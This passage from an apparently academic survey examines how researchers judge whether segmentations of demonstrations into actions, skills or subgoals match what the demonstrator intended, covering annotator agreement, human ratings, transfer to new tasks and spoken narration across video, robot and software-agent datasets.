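Moltisanti and colleagues then gave a different group of people more detailed instructions for marking the same actions. These rules, called the Rubicon Boundaries, come from a psychological model of how people move from forming an intention to achieving a goal. The annotator marks a pre-actional phase, which contains only the last preliminary movement before the action proper, and an actional phase, which lasts until the person achieves the goal. For cutting a pepper, the action starts when the knife moves toward the pepper, not when the person fetches the knife.

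Average overlap rose from 0.63 to 0.83, and its standard deviation fell from 0.22 to 0.11. For two ten-second segments, the rise in overlap is like reducing the offset between them from 2.3 seconds to 0.9. The rules were harder to use outside the university. Only a quarter of crowd workers correctly answered two control questions about them, and agreement improved only slightly for the two actions that crowd workers marked.

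The annotators learned from these rules which of several reasonable moments to mark, but nothing new about the person in the video. Moltisanti and colleagues had noticed that many existing annotations start an action when the hands come into view and end it when they leave. If every annotator followed that rule exactly, agreement would be almost perfect, but the marks would depend on where the camera was pointing. High agreement therefore shows that people share a convention, but not whether it follows the demonstrator's plan, since viewers would also agree if they all made the same wrong guess.

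The Rubicon rules at least refer to goals, and a recognition model's accuracy on one dataset rose from 61.2% with the original marks to 65.6% with marks that follow the rules. That is good evidence that consistent marks are useful for training, but they can be useful whatever they track. Moltisanti and colleagues also say that their rules don't determine how finely to divide actions, such as whether cutting up a whole tomato is one action or many.

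Kinetics-GEBD does address granularity. Its annotators had to divide each clip "1 level deeper" than the event it shows, so that a long jump becomes running, jumping and landing. Shou and colleagues gave examples but did not define a level exactly. They trained about 40 annotators on batches of 100 clips and corrected them when they marked too much or too little detail. They then checked the annotators weekly and removed anyone who needed retraining more than three times. Five annotators marked each clip.

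Most clips scored above 0.5 for consistency, measured as the average F1 between pairs of annotators at tolerances of 0.2 to 1 second. Some of the remaining disagreement came from carelessness. When the researchers checked a few clips from each range of scores, they found more mistakes in the less consistent ones. They also accept that a clip usually has two or three correct divisions, because people interpret "one level" differently.

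The Kinetics-GEBD rules also show that a shared convention for marking boundaries can have little to do with anyone's plan. Annotators mark changes in brightness, such as a light coming on, and cuts made by a video editor. A good detector has to find these boundaries too, even if the person in the clip did not change what she was doing. Changes of action account for 63.6% of the boundaries, and even these include a runner changing direction and each new push-up in a series.

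#### Merging the annotators

Researchers who want a single set of boundaries have to combine the annotators' marks. Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues (2025) recorded nine people in their own kitchens for *HD-EPIC*. The participants later watched their videos and described each action aloud, and at least three crowd workers marked when each action started and ended.

To combine the marks, Perrett and colleagues rank the workers by how well they agree with the others on the three actions, in a batch of ten, where they agree least. If the best two workers' segments overlap by more than 0.5, the final segment covers everything either of them marked. Otherwise it is the best worker's segment. For example, if one worker marks 10.0 to 12.0 seconds and the other 10.4 to 12.8, they share 1.6 of the 2.8 seconds they cover together, an overlap of 0.57. The final segment then runs from 10.0 to 12.8,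 a longer segment than either worker marked. The researchers merge segments this way to avoid making them too tight.

They also set a minimum agreement of 0.3 for each batch. If a batch falls below it, up to three new workers redo it, and if that fails too, the researchers arrange manual annotation. This is sensible quality control, but agreement in the finished dataset is partly a result of this selection. The workers also mark exact times for actions that someone else performed and described. Someone who says she picked up the sponge "to scrub the pan" may feel that she started scrubbing some time before the moment the workers marked.

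#### When the marks bear on a plan

Sometimes other evidence connects the viewers' marks to what the person meant to do, as the competition rules did in the skating study. 50Salads offers similar evidence because its cooks followed recipe steps that, according to Ding and colleagues, the researchers had drawn at random from a statistical model of recipes. Marks that follow the recipe should therefore track the cooks' plan fairly well, though the annotators still chose any finer cuts within a step. In Assembly101, another dataset in the survey, people took toys apart and put them back together without instructions. There is no assigned list of steps to compare with the annotators' divisions, even if they divided the work just as carefully.

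### Stable boundaries, changing labels

Another way to test how much boundaries reveal is to have the same person mark the same material more than once. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) does this with text rather than video. One expert reader divided English translations of three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment with one of seven story functions, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". The reader annotated each myth three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months.

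Shvets measured agreement between the readings with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For boundaries, kappa was 0.73, 0.66 and 0.47 in the three myths. For labels it was 0.29, 0.20 and 0.17, even though the reader had invented the labels. The changes followed a pattern in two of the myths, where the reader tended to go through the same functions in each reading but started them one piece of text earlier or later. Three families of language models each annotated the myths ten times and showed no consistent gap between boundary and label agreement. Their labels were more stable than the reader's, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85.

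The study is small, with one reader and three texts, and a translated myth differs from a recording of someone washing up. Shvets's schema also has no right answers, so the study can't show which reading was better. But it is a clear case of a person repeatedly finding the same boundaries while changing their mind about what the parts are for. Similarly, viewers of the reversed skating video found the edges of the jumps but mistook beginnings for endings. If the same is true of household activity, a system could match viewers' boundaries very well and we would still learn little from it about purposes, as with LOVE in the grid world.

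### Predicting several divisions

Kinetics-GEBD keeps all five annotators' marks, but the usual way of scoring uses only one set. Shou and colleagues compare a system's output with each annotator's marks and keep the highest F1. This avoids penalizing a system for matching one reasonable viewer rather than another. But it also gives the system several chances on every clip, and the system can be scored against an annotator who marked coarse boundaries on one clip and one who marked fine boundaries on the next.

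Hwang and colleagues' system, DiffGEBD, produces several divisions of the same video instead of one. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise step by step into a set of boundaries for the video, so different starting noise can give different boundaries. The model trains on one annotator's marks at a time, so it learns to produce divisions that a single viewer might make instead of a blend of all of them. A setting controls how varied the results are. However, Hwang and colleagues use at most four of the five annotations, which they choose by consistency score.

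To evaluate the set of predictions, they average two quantities:

- for each prediction, its F1 with the closest annotator;
- for each annotator, their F1 with the closest prediction.

The harmonic mean of the two averages is the symmetric F1. Suppose three annotators mark only the end of a rinse, while two mark that moment and two other moments. The F1 between the coarse division and the fine one is 0.5. A system that always gives the coarse division gets a perfect score under the usual rule, since it matches three annotators exactly. Its first average is 1 and its second is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/5 = 0.8, so its symmetric F1 is 0.89. A system that gives both divisions has a symmetric F1 of 1. Hwang and colleagues also report a diversity score, the average of 1 − F1 over all pairs of predictions, including each prediction with itself. It is 0 for the system that always gives the coarse division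 and 0.25 for the one that gives each division once. High diversity is not good in itself, since random boundaries would also be diverse.

A set of divisions seems to represent viewers better than a single reference. The test is then whether some viewer would make a given division and whether the system covers the ways viewers differ, rather than whether the division is correct. A robot could treat the set as a list of candidates and narrow it down with other evidence, for example by asking the demonstrator. But how often a division appears in the set depends on how often annotators chose it, so the most frequent one is only the most popular among viewers. For the mug, the set might contain divisions with and without the walk to the sink, but none that leave out the rinse as a step.

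## Human ratings of learned skills and segmentations

Boundary scores compare a system's division with one that a viewer made beforehand. Researchers can also ask people to judge the finished division or clips of the learned skills. Raters can then object to problems that a boundary score ignores, such as a wrong label, and this approach doesn't treat one annotator's cuts as the correct answer. The table lists the main designs.

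| Design | What people do | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Put several divisions of one recording in order | People prefer this division to the others on offer |
| Naming | Choose a name for a learned skill after watching clips of it | Different people see the same action in it |
| Predicting | Say what the learner will do in a new situation | People understand the learner |
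| Rating | Accept, reject or score a single division | People find little wrong with it |

### Ranking the annotations against a machine

Li and colleagues recruited 33 volunteers online and gave each 20 cooking clips from Breakfast. For each clip, the volunteers saw five segmentations in shuffled order: the dataset's own annotations and the outputs of OTAS and three earlier methods. They ranked the five without any guidance on how fine the divisions should be. First place earned 5 points and last place earned 1.

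| Segmentation | Average score |
|---|---|
| OTAS | 3.33 |
| Dataset annotations | 3.17 |
| ABD | 2.93 |
| TW-FINCH | 2.72 |
| CTE | 2.50 |

A segmentation's score in a complete ranking is 1 plus the number of rivals it beat. OTAS therefore beat about 2.3 of its four rivals on average and the annotations beat about 2.2, while random ranking would give 2. The preference for OTAS is slight, and Li and colleagues report no significance test. The lead of 0.16 would be a little under two standard errors if all 660 rankings were independent, but everyone probably saw the same 20 clips, so a quirk of one clip could affect 33 rankings. The scores also add up to 14.66 instead of the 15 that complete rankings would give, a shortfall twice the size of the lead.

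Li and colleagues conclude that the annotations are sometimes counterintuitive. Besides the uneven granularity in the bread-cutting videos, they found that the annotators treated adding salt and adding pepper as one action, whereas viewers tended to separate them. The cook may have intended a single step, "season the eggs", or a separate step for each shaker, and neither the annotation nor the viewers' preference can show which.

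The study weakens the case for treating the annotations as correct. Many of OTAS's boundaries differed from the annotated ones, yet volunteers ranked its segmentations at least as high as the annotations, so a mismatch isn't necessarily an error. The annotations may still be adequate for comparing systems, since the volunteers ranked the four automatic methods in the same order as the strict boundary score on Breakfast.

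### Naming and predicting

*Playable Video Generation* (2021) presents a system that learned seven actions from unlabeled videos of tennis matches. From each of 23 starting frames, the system generated one clip per action by repeating that action. People chose a name for each clip from "left", "right", "forward", "backward", "hit the ball", "stay" and "other". Their agreement was 0.47 by Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa that allows more than two raters. Agreement was 0.07 or less for four adapted versions of earlier methods.

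Most of the disagreement arose when the player hit the ball while moving. Both names fit such a clip, but people could choose only one. Agreement on names also doesn't show that a system has found the right number of actions, because two learned actions can share a name without lowering the score. Here, two of the seven learned actions were hits. People also had to choose from a list of names, so if a player thought of "get to the net and finish the point" as a single action, nobody could have said so.

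Prediction tests have a definite right answer because researchers can run the learner and see what it does. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), 147 participants saw a summary of an agent's policy and predicted its actions in states that the summary left out. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) comes closer to testing separate skills. Its participants had to choose the correct summary of a capability from eight options and work out which sequence of capabilities would take the agent to a goal.

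*Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) describes a version in which the demonstrators also make the predictions. Each participant gave a robot five demonstrations of how to reach a set of goals on a grid, and later predicted which goal, if any, the robot would reach from each of five random starting positions. A wrong prediction could mean that the robot had learned something the participant didn't mean to teach, or that the participant didn't understand how the robot learns.

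In all three studies, the right answer depends on what the agent or robot does. People could learn to predict a skill such as LOVE's "fetch the object above you" accurately even though no demonstrator had that skill in mind. A prediction test would give more direct evidence of the demonstrator's plan if people had to predict her actions, such as what she would do with the mug if the drying rack were full.

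### Rating one division at a time

*Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation* (Lu and Pan, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of inferred segments. Its method uses changes in motion to divide recordings of a two-armed robot, then uses a vision-language model to describe what each arm and the robot's body are doing in each phase. Nine people reviewed the results for 29 household tasks, with three recordings of each task and three reviewers per recording. They judged whether the boundaries divided the motion fairly and whether the labels gave the right action and target, answering "Fair", "Not fair" or "Cannot judge".

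| What people judged | Share accepted | All three reviewers accepted | Expected if reviewers objected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time divisions | 90.5% | 73.5% | 72% |
| Labels for the robot's body | 90.7% | 77.3% | 75% |
| Labels for the arms | 78.7% | 56.7% | 48% |

The last column gives the figure expected if each reviewer accepted items at the overall rate, independently of the others. The actual figure for time divisions is close to this, so the reviewers mostly objected to different clips. Their objections may reflect personal standards more than obvious faults. The three reviewers with annotation experience accepted 86.3% of the time divisions, compared with 92.5% for the other six. The reviewers objected to the same arm labels more often than chance would predict, which suggests that some of those labels were plainly wrong.

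In the clothes-folding task, reviewers accepted 96.2% of the time divisions but only 66.0% of the labels. Lu and Pan note that small adjustments with both hands can have several plausible descriptions.

Nobody rated a rival division, so it is hard to judge how good 90.5% is. Cutting videos into equal parts did surprisingly well on the looser boundary scores, and reviewers might have rated many of those parts as fair. Reviewers can also accept conflicting divisions. If all three divisions of the mug recording were rated "Fair", the ratings would give no reason to choose among them.

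#### Ratings of subgoals

*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that infers a hierarchy of subgoals from screenshots, clicks and keystrokes recorded during office work. Two annotators checked the results for 20 sessions. One question was whether each subgoal grouped activities that served a single recognizable objective. The annotators gave the same answer in 85% of 995 pairs of judgments, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.48. Most answers were positive, so chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement.

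The researchers hid the workers' assigned tasks from the system. Two language models then judged whether the system had recovered the assigned task in each of 38 sessions. One judged that it had in 36 sessions, and the other in 34. The judges had a known answer to check against for the whole task, but the evaluation of the subgoals rested only on their opinions.

The recordings came from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), in which Wang, Shao and colleagues hired 48 freelancers and inferred steps from their screen activity. They used a language model to check whether the actions in each step matched its stated subgoal and whether neighboring steps were distinct. The model's judgments agreed with human judgments with kappas of 0.64 and 0.78. Neither study asked the workers whether the inferred steps were the ones they had been following.

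The newer study also shows that a less informative division can score higher on such ratings. A simplified version of the system produced 8.6 subgoals per session, and a language-model judge found 99.1% of them coherent. The complete system produced 19.5, and 85.7% passed. The researchers attribute the simplified version's higher rate to its coarseness. Even a subgoal as broad as "do the assigned work" would pass easily.

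In the complete system, the subgoals that failed were mostly stretches when someone was fixing a mistake, checking a result or finding their place again after switching tasks. These are a real part of how people work, and 89% of sessions contained some error correction. A hierarchy that includes them in broader steps is tidier and gets higher ratings, but it describes less of what the worker was trying to do at each moment.

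#### What a name adds

In *SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026), 12 novices programmed a simulated robot in ordinary language and rated, on a seven-point scale, how well its skills fit the task. The system that learned reusable skills scored higher than a baseline without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Woods and Seifi also asked participants whether the learned skills were meaningful, but they don't report the answers.

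These skills came from compressing programs that the system had written, so there was no demonstrator's plan to recover. A language model named each skill partly from users' requests, producing names such as "hand_object_to_user". A sensible name could make an arbitrary sequence of movements seem purposeful. Researchers could test how much names affect ratings by having some people rate the clips without names and others rate them with names taken from different skills.

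### "Meaningful" by the researchers' own judgment

Many papers call their learned skills meaningful without input from anyone outside the project. Jiang and colleagues, who developed LOVE, inspected its skills themselves and compared the boundaries with a decomposition they considered natural. They also say that skills from a rival method, Discovery of Deep Options with a minimum skill length, appear semantically meaningful. Those skills moved toward objects but stopped at seemingly random places, so skills can be "meaningful" in this sense even if most of their boundaries are wrong.

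Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories*, describe their skills as meaningful and in line with human intuition, and illustrate this with a visualization of the model's internal representations. Part of the apparent order comes from the method, which finds the most typical sequence of skills for each task and forces every recording of that task to follow it. If one demonstrator rinsed the mug before clearing the plates and everyone else did the reverse, her recording would get the others' sequence.

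*Segmentation of Robot Movements using Position and Contact Forces* (2019) describes its segments as "intuitively meaningful" but acknowledges that success is partly subjective and depends on the user and the context.

Human judgments can also enter during training. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), a person sorts clips of behavior into categories, and the system uses the labels to shape its skills. People may well recognize the resulting skills, but partly because of this training, so their recognition isn't independent evidence about anyone's plan.

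### Clear divisions and intended ones

All these judgments depend on whether a division makes sense to the rater. For the woman who clears the table while talking on the phone, raters would probably approve of "carry the mug to the sink, rinse it, put it on the rack", which is clear, familiar and matches the video. They might find the division she was following, "get the mug off the table, leave it out of the way", strange because it skips the rinse.

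A defender of ratings can reply that raters and demonstrators think in similar ways, because they have done similar chores, learned the same verbs and spent their lives working out what other people are doing. If a division seems natural to nearly everyone who watches, it probably seemed natural to the person in the video too. The skating study supports this, because even novices tended to mark boundaries near the starts and ends of jumps and spins, which the skater almost certainly intended.

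This is a good reason to expect ratings to carry some information, but how much depends on how often raters accept clear divisions that the demonstrator did not follow. Suppose they accept 95% of the divisions that demonstrators followed and 85% of the clear alternatives a system might propose. Raters would then be only about 1.1 times as likely to accept a division the demonstrator followed as one of these alternatives, but 3 times as likely to reject the alternative. With numbers like these, ratings would help discard bad divisions but do little to confirm good ones.

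The reply is also weakest when someone has an unusual reason for what she does, because shared experience leads the raters to assume the usual one. These are the cases where an observer most needs help. When someone does an ordinary thing for the ordinary reason, a robot could guess the steps from general knowledge without any ratings.

Testing whether inferred decompositions match what demonstrators intended requires a record of how the demonstrators themselves divided the task. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)^2* (2025), sixteen people taught a robot a long task and marked the end of each segment as they went. One of them placed seven markers and skipped three of the points where the designers had ended a subtask, so a demonstrator's division can differ from the one the designers expect.

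Researchers could show strangers such a recording with four divisions in shuffled order: the demonstrator's own, the designers', another demonstrator's, and one into equal parts. Each should have the same number of segments, so that the strangers can't simply favor coarser divisions. If shared understanding makes the divisions that people find clear more likely to be the intended ones, the strangers should rank the demonstrator's own division above the others more often than chance.

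Marking segments may change how a demonstrator thinks about the task, so a second test should instead assign demonstrators a purpose beforehand. Huang and colleagues' kitchen videos would suit this, since only some of the assigned goals included moving the blocking object to a new place. Viewers could say whether "put the crackers in storage" was one of the person's subgoals. If they said yes equally often whether or not it was part of the assigned goal, they would be judging the movement rather than the purpose.

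## Transfer to new tasks as evidence

Ratings depend on people's opinions of a division. Researchers can avoid this by giving the inferred skills to a learner and checking whether it learns new tasks faster than it would without them. If the old tasks consist of real parts and the new tasks reuse them, a learner that already has those parts only has to work out their order. A large speedup therefore suggests that the system found the real parts.

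Transfer to new tasks may not show whether a learner has inferred the parts the demonstrator intended. A learner might gain nothing from the intended parts, or it might gain just as much from parts nobody had in mind. The same researcher usually designs both the training tasks and the new ones, so the parts those tasks share may reflect the designer's intentions rather than the demonstrator's.

### Three objects and five

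Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the skills their compression method, LOVE, had learned from the 2,000 grid-world demonstrations would help a new agent pick up three or five objects in a given order. The demonstrations all involved picking up three. The new agent learned by trial and error, with at most 50 steps per attempt, and could use both ordinary actions, such as moving up one square, and the learned skills. Some versions of the new task gave a point for each correct object (dense rewards), while others gave a single point for completing the whole list (sparse rewards).

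The table compares LOVE with the two likelihood methods, in their versions with a minimum skill length.

| Method | Boundary F1 | Three objects | Five objects, dense rewards | Five objects, sparse rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 0.92 | Learned quickly | Learned quickly | High scores |
| Discovery of Deep Options | 0.35 | About as good as LOVE | Solved, with over eight times as many steps | No points |
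| VTA | 0.36 | No better than having no skills | Some objects, never all five | No points |

The results for three objects count against the argument. Discovery of Deep Options put most of its boundaries in the wrong places, yet its skills helped about as much as LOVE's. Those skills consistently moved the agent toward objects, and an agent that is often near objects will soon pick some up. VTA scored almost the same as Discovery of Deep Options on boundaries, but its skills didn't help at all. So boundary accuracy didn't predict usefulness here, presumably because what a skill does between its boundaries matters too.

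With five objects, skills that stopped short of the object became a serious handicap. Suppose an agent chooses skills at random and each choice has a one in six chance of being right. If fetching an object takes one choice, the agent fetches three objects in order once in 216 attempts and five once in 7,776. If the skills stop halfway, so that each object takes two choices, it fetches three once in 46,656 attempts and five once in about 60 million. Stopping halfway therefore makes success 216 times less likely with three objects and 7,776 times less likely with five. Real agents narrow this gap by learning as they go, but with sparse rewards they have nothing to learn from until they complete the whole list once.

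The five-object result is good evidence that LOVE found real structure in the tasks, but that structure may come from the rules of the game. The new tasks reward picking up the right objects, so a skill that ends at a pickup ends when the agent needs to choose what to do next. The search program that produced the demonstrations aimed for particular objects, but LOVE's skills did not, so the most useful skills in the experiment were not the demonstrator's.

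Jiang and colleagues got a similar result when the agent worked from images of a three-dimensional room. After demonstrations with two objects, only LOVE's skills led to near-perfect scores on new tasks with four objects.

### New combinations in a kitchen

Qiu and colleagues, who treat subgoals as selections, tested transfer in a simulated kitchen. The training demonstrations covered two tasks. One involved the kettle, the bottom burner, the top burner and a sliding cabinet, in that order. The other involved the microwave, the same two burners and a hinged cabinet. The new tasks swapped the last steps, so the kettle task ended with the hinged cabinet and the microwave task with the sliding one. In a harder test, the agent saw four-step demonstrations and had to perform a five-step task.

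They compared their method with H-AIRL, Directed-info GAIL and Option-GAIL, which also learn skills from demonstrations. Over five training runs, their method earned higher returns than all three on both four-step tasks, and they report that it also handled the five-step task. They plot the returns as learning curves without a table of final values, so the lead is hard to quantify.

Qiu and colleagues take the results as support for their account of subgoals, but they also mention another possible reason their method did better. One competing method trains up to five neural networks together, which can be unstable, while theirs finds the subtasks before it trains the policy. A more stable method could do better even if its subtasks were no closer to the true ones. Running the same two-stage training with deliberately wrong subtasks would separate these explanations.

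Their settings raise another doubt. They list five subtasks for the kitchen, but the first pair of training tasks involves six different objects. The method did well, but if they used five subtasks throughout, at least one learned subtask had to cover two objects, or one object had no subtask of its own.

### When skills help at all

Real skills can also fail to help a learner. In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) analyze deterministic environments where the only reward comes at the goal. To measure how hard it is to learn from experience already collected, they multiply the number of available actions by the average length of the shortest solution. Skills shorten solutions but add actions, so they can make this product larger or smaller.

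Suppose there are four actions and a single solution of ten steps. The product of options and choices is 4 × 10 = 40. Adding one skill that performs five of the steps gives five options and six choices, so the product falls to 30. An agent that chooses at random also finds the solution more often, about once in 15,600 attempts instead of once in a million. If six more skills are added that are no use for this task, the product rises to 11 × 6 = 66, and random choice succeeds only once in 1.8 million attempts, which is worse than with no skills. The six extra skills could all be real parts of other tasks, so a robot that had correctly learned every step of cooking dinner might be slower to learn to wash a mug.

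Li and colleagues prove that in worlds where solutions have few regularities to exploit, adding any fixed sequences of actions makes learning harder. They measure this lack of regularity with an incompressibility score, which is near 0 when solutions are easy to compress and near 1 when they are almost random. They also ran LOVE on four problems and compared how much practice an agent needed with and without LOVE's skills.

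| Problem | Incompressibility | Practice needed with LOVE's skills, as a share of practice without |
|---|---|---|
| Walking along a cliff edge | 0.00 | 0.000007 |
| Picking up two objects in a grid | 0.15 | 0.00023 |
| Sliding-tile puzzle with eight tiles | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 2 × 2 Rubik's cube | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Whenever the skills failed to help, Li and colleagues recorded the share as 1, so the last two averages may hide some slowdowns.

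The same method cut practice several thousandfold in the grid and by about a quarter on the cube. The size of a speedup depends heavily on how repetitive a problem's solutions are, so this difference doesn't show that LOVE captured the structure of the grid demonstrations thousands of times better. A person who solves the cube in well-rehearsed stages has a definite plan, but a learner might still gain little from copying the stages.

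According to the same analysis, skills help an agent find the goal by chance more than they help it learn from what it has already seen, which fits the success of skills that merely drift toward objects. The ideal skill in this theory solves every problem from any starting point, so it reduces learning to a single choice without dividing the task into parts.

### Fixed-length chunks and meaningful segments

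Many robots that learn by imitation now predict a fixed number of actions at once, perhaps 20, and carry out some or all of them before predicting again. These action chunks end after a set number of actions regardless of what the robot is doing, so they are a good control for meaningful segments, much like cutting a video into equal parts when scoring boundaries. If segments are useful because they are meaningful, they should outperform chunks. Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether they do.

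The clearest gains from meaningful segments come from the video game Minecraft. In *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict a player's next action. They placed a boundary wherever the model's error jumped, and also used events in the game's log, such as crafting an item. They then retrained two existing agents on the resulting segments, one originally trained on 128-frame segments and the other on segments of random length. Performance on short tasks, such as chopping down trees, rose by an average of 63.7% for the first agent and 52.1% for the second. On long tasks, such as making an iron pickaxe from nothing, systems built on such agents improved by 11.3% and 20.8%.

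These are averages of relative gains, which give more weight to changes on tasks with low starting scores. A rise from 19% to 44% counts as a 132% gain, while a fall from 97% to 88% counts as a 9% loss. Still, most tasks improved, some by a lot.

Deng and colleagues also give a theorem linking jumps in error to changes of skill. It assumes that players rarely switch skills, act predictably while using one, and do something surprising when they switch. The researchers didn't ask any players whether the boundaries matched what they were doing. They report that the method becomes unstable in fights and produces many short segments, although a player in a fight may have one aim throughout.

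*FOCI Policy* (2026) reports a smaller advantage. Its robot learns the movements around each grasp and placement, which the method finds from changepoints in the demonstration. On five simulated tasks, such as putting a phone on its base, the robot succeeded 69.6% of the time with these segments, 64.5% with fixed segments of 20 frames, 49.9% with fixed segments of 10 frames and 38.6% with no segments. The changepoint segments averaged about 19 frames, so the better fixed length was close to the typical length of a real interaction. Fixed segments of that length gave more than four-fifths of the improvement over no segments. The remaining lead of five points is a little under two standard errors if the trials were independent.

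*ELMO* (2026) finds that a robot performs almost as well when the boundaries between its plans match grasps less closely. The robot learns when to make a new plan, and early in training the researchers steer the boundaries toward moments picked out by a motion rule. With steering, 82% of grasps had a boundary within two steps, compared with 39% without it and 21% for randomly placed boundaries. Yet without steering, the average number of subtasks the robot completed in a row, out of five, fell only from 4.04 to 3.90. Replacing the learned boundaries with fixed chunks gave 3.89. Cutting off the wrist camera's step-by-step feedback lowered the average by about one subtask. The researchers conclude that learned boundaries help but are "not critical".

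Perhaps the results differ because the segments are used differently. In Minecraft, each training segment also serves as an example of what the agent should do, so a segment that covers half of one activity and half of another is an unclear instruction. ELMO's robot keeps watching its hand and correcting its movements within a segment, so a slightly late boundary does less harm.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, explain how chunks with arbitrary edges can help. A robot partway through a chunk is acting on an old observation. On 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, a robot choosing one action at a time did as well as one using chunks, provided it also acted on an old observation. People's actions were easiest to predict from what the camera had shown ten steps earlier. In other settings,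 chunks had a further benefit, because a policy that learns to predict actions at many different delays behaves like several policies working together, which makes it more robust. When Lazzati and colleagues ran such a policy with random delays and no chunks, it matched chunking in every setting they tried.

The delay may reflect something about the demonstrators, such as their reaction time. But the delay doesn't depend on where a chunk starts or ends, so a way of dividing the task can help a robot for reasons unrelated to anyone's subgoals.

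### Subgoals for a software agent

A language model can use a demonstration by reading it, without being trained on it. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, 85 editing tasks in Google Slides. The model received either no demonstration, a flat list of clicks and keystrokes, or the same actions grouped under named subgoals such as "Open text box tool". It passed a task if it succeeded in at least two of three attempts.

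On 43 vague tasks, such as making a slide look more professional, the model passed 76.7% without a demonstration, 86.0% with a flat list and 90.7% with subgoals. On 42 precisely worded tasks, it passed between 85.7% and 88.1% in every condition, so neither format helped when the instructions were already clear.

The model failed six vague tasks on its own but passed them with either a flat list of steps or steps grouped into subgoals. The whole gap between the formats comes from two other tasks, which the model passed without a demonstration but failed with a flat list. In one, the model had to make a title and subtitle consistent, and the flat list mixed up the steps for the two. Grouping the steps fixed this. Across all 85 tasks, grouping alone beat the flat list on three tasks and lost on one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.63 on an exact test).

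Even a large advantage would be weak evidence about the users' plans, because fixed rules produced the subgoals. The rules start a new group when someone moves to another part of the screen or switches from navigating to entering data, and they keep together keystrokes that form one operation. Xing and colleagues present the fact that this requires no user input as a strength. Their experiment supports giving a model an organized list. They could test whether the right organization matters by adding a condition with the same actions in plausible but wrong groups.

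### Useful parts and intended parts

Whether a part is useful and whether the demonstrator intended it are separate questions, and all four combinations can occur.

| | Helps with new tasks | Doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | Turning on a burner, for a cook whose recipe calls for it and a robot that will cook other recipes | Turning the mug's handle to the left on the rack, for a left-handed person whose robot can grasp it from any side |
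| **Not intended** | A chunk of 20 actions | VTA's skills in the grid world |

Turning the handle is a personal habit. The woman does it on purpose every time and would mention it if asked to list every step. A robot loses nothing by skipping it, and learning it as a skill would give the robot an extra option to consider on every new task. A division that leaves out this step would therefore score better on a transfer test, even though she meant to do it.

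Copying a step the demonstrator intended can even hurt performance on a new task. In the Google Slides study, the model passed two of the precisely worded tasks in all three attempts without a demonstration, but failed them in every attempt with one, whatever the demonstration's format. Xing and colleagues traced the failures to colors or coordinates in the demonstration that didn't fit the new task. The person who recorded it may well have chosen those values deliberately.

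Transfer tests would give more evidence about the demonstrator's plan if the demonstrator judged the result. Suppose the woman who was clearing the table before her guests arrived asks the robot to do the same with the plates. If it has learned "wash each thing and put it on the rack", it may still be washing when the guests arrive. If it has learned "get things off the table and out of the way", it will finish in time. The woman would prefer the second robot, even though a researcher who scored clean plates would prefer the first. Her judgment depends on what she was trying to do, so it gives evidence about her plan that someone else's score can't.

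## Narration and annotation in words

The woman who cleared the table could also have said what she was doing, at the sink or afterwards. Many datasets pair recordings with words, and researchers sometimes treat the words as a record of the person's intentions. Whether that is reasonable depends on who supplies the words and when.

| Who supplies the words | When | What they might say about the mug | Target |
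|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator | During the task | "Taking this to the sink" | The plan reported, and probably the plan followed at that moment |
| The demonstrator | Afterwards | "I washed the mug" | The plan reported |
| Someone watching | Afterwards | "Right hand, rinse mug" | The division observers see |
| Whoever sets the task | Beforehand | "Please clear the table" | The plan followed, if the demonstrator accepts the instruction |

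An instruction given beforehand can't have been inferred from the recording, but it often specifies only the final goal. In *HEIR*, for example, a person asks a robot for something out loud. Annotators work out what the person wants from the speech, the person's gaze and the camera images, and they mark the robot's subtasks separately. A language model then writes a subgoal for each marked stretch, so the subgoals come from the annotators and the model rather than from the person who made the request.

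### Speaking during the task

For the dataset *REASSEMBLE* (2025), an operator remotely controlled a robot to assemble a board of parts and take it apart. The operator named each action aloud while doing it and pressed a key to mark the boundaries between segments. A speech recognition program transcribed the words, and the researchers checked the transcripts by hand.

This comes close to recording a demonstrator's own division of the task as she makes it, but the vocabulary is limited. The researchers listed every valid combination of action and object and used the list to catch errors. An operator who removed one part only to reach another couldn't have given that reason in a valid label.

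In *SuperSuit* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the operator can speak more freely. She wears a suit with jointed arms that match a robot's, and can either control the robot with it or do the task herself while the suit records her movements. In both cases she says into a headset microphone which subtask she is on.

Operators often describe an action before or after they do it, so the timing of their speech does not reliably mark where a subtask begins or ends. Chen and colleagues therefore combine speech with motion. One program transcribes the words with their times, and another lists pauses, grasps, switches between arms, and the starts and stops of walking. A language model uses both to propose when each subtask begins and ends, and a person corrects the times and the wording.

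A model's proposed boundaries between subtasks were checked on 100 recordings of crate stacking, each with five subtasks and four internal boundaries. Of the 400 proposed times, 327 (82%) were within a second of the corrected ones. Correcting a recording took 15 seconds on average, versus 37 seconds for marking it from scratch. The check didn't count boundaries that the model missed or invented. The person correcting the times also started from the proposals, and so may have left slightly wrong ones unchanged.

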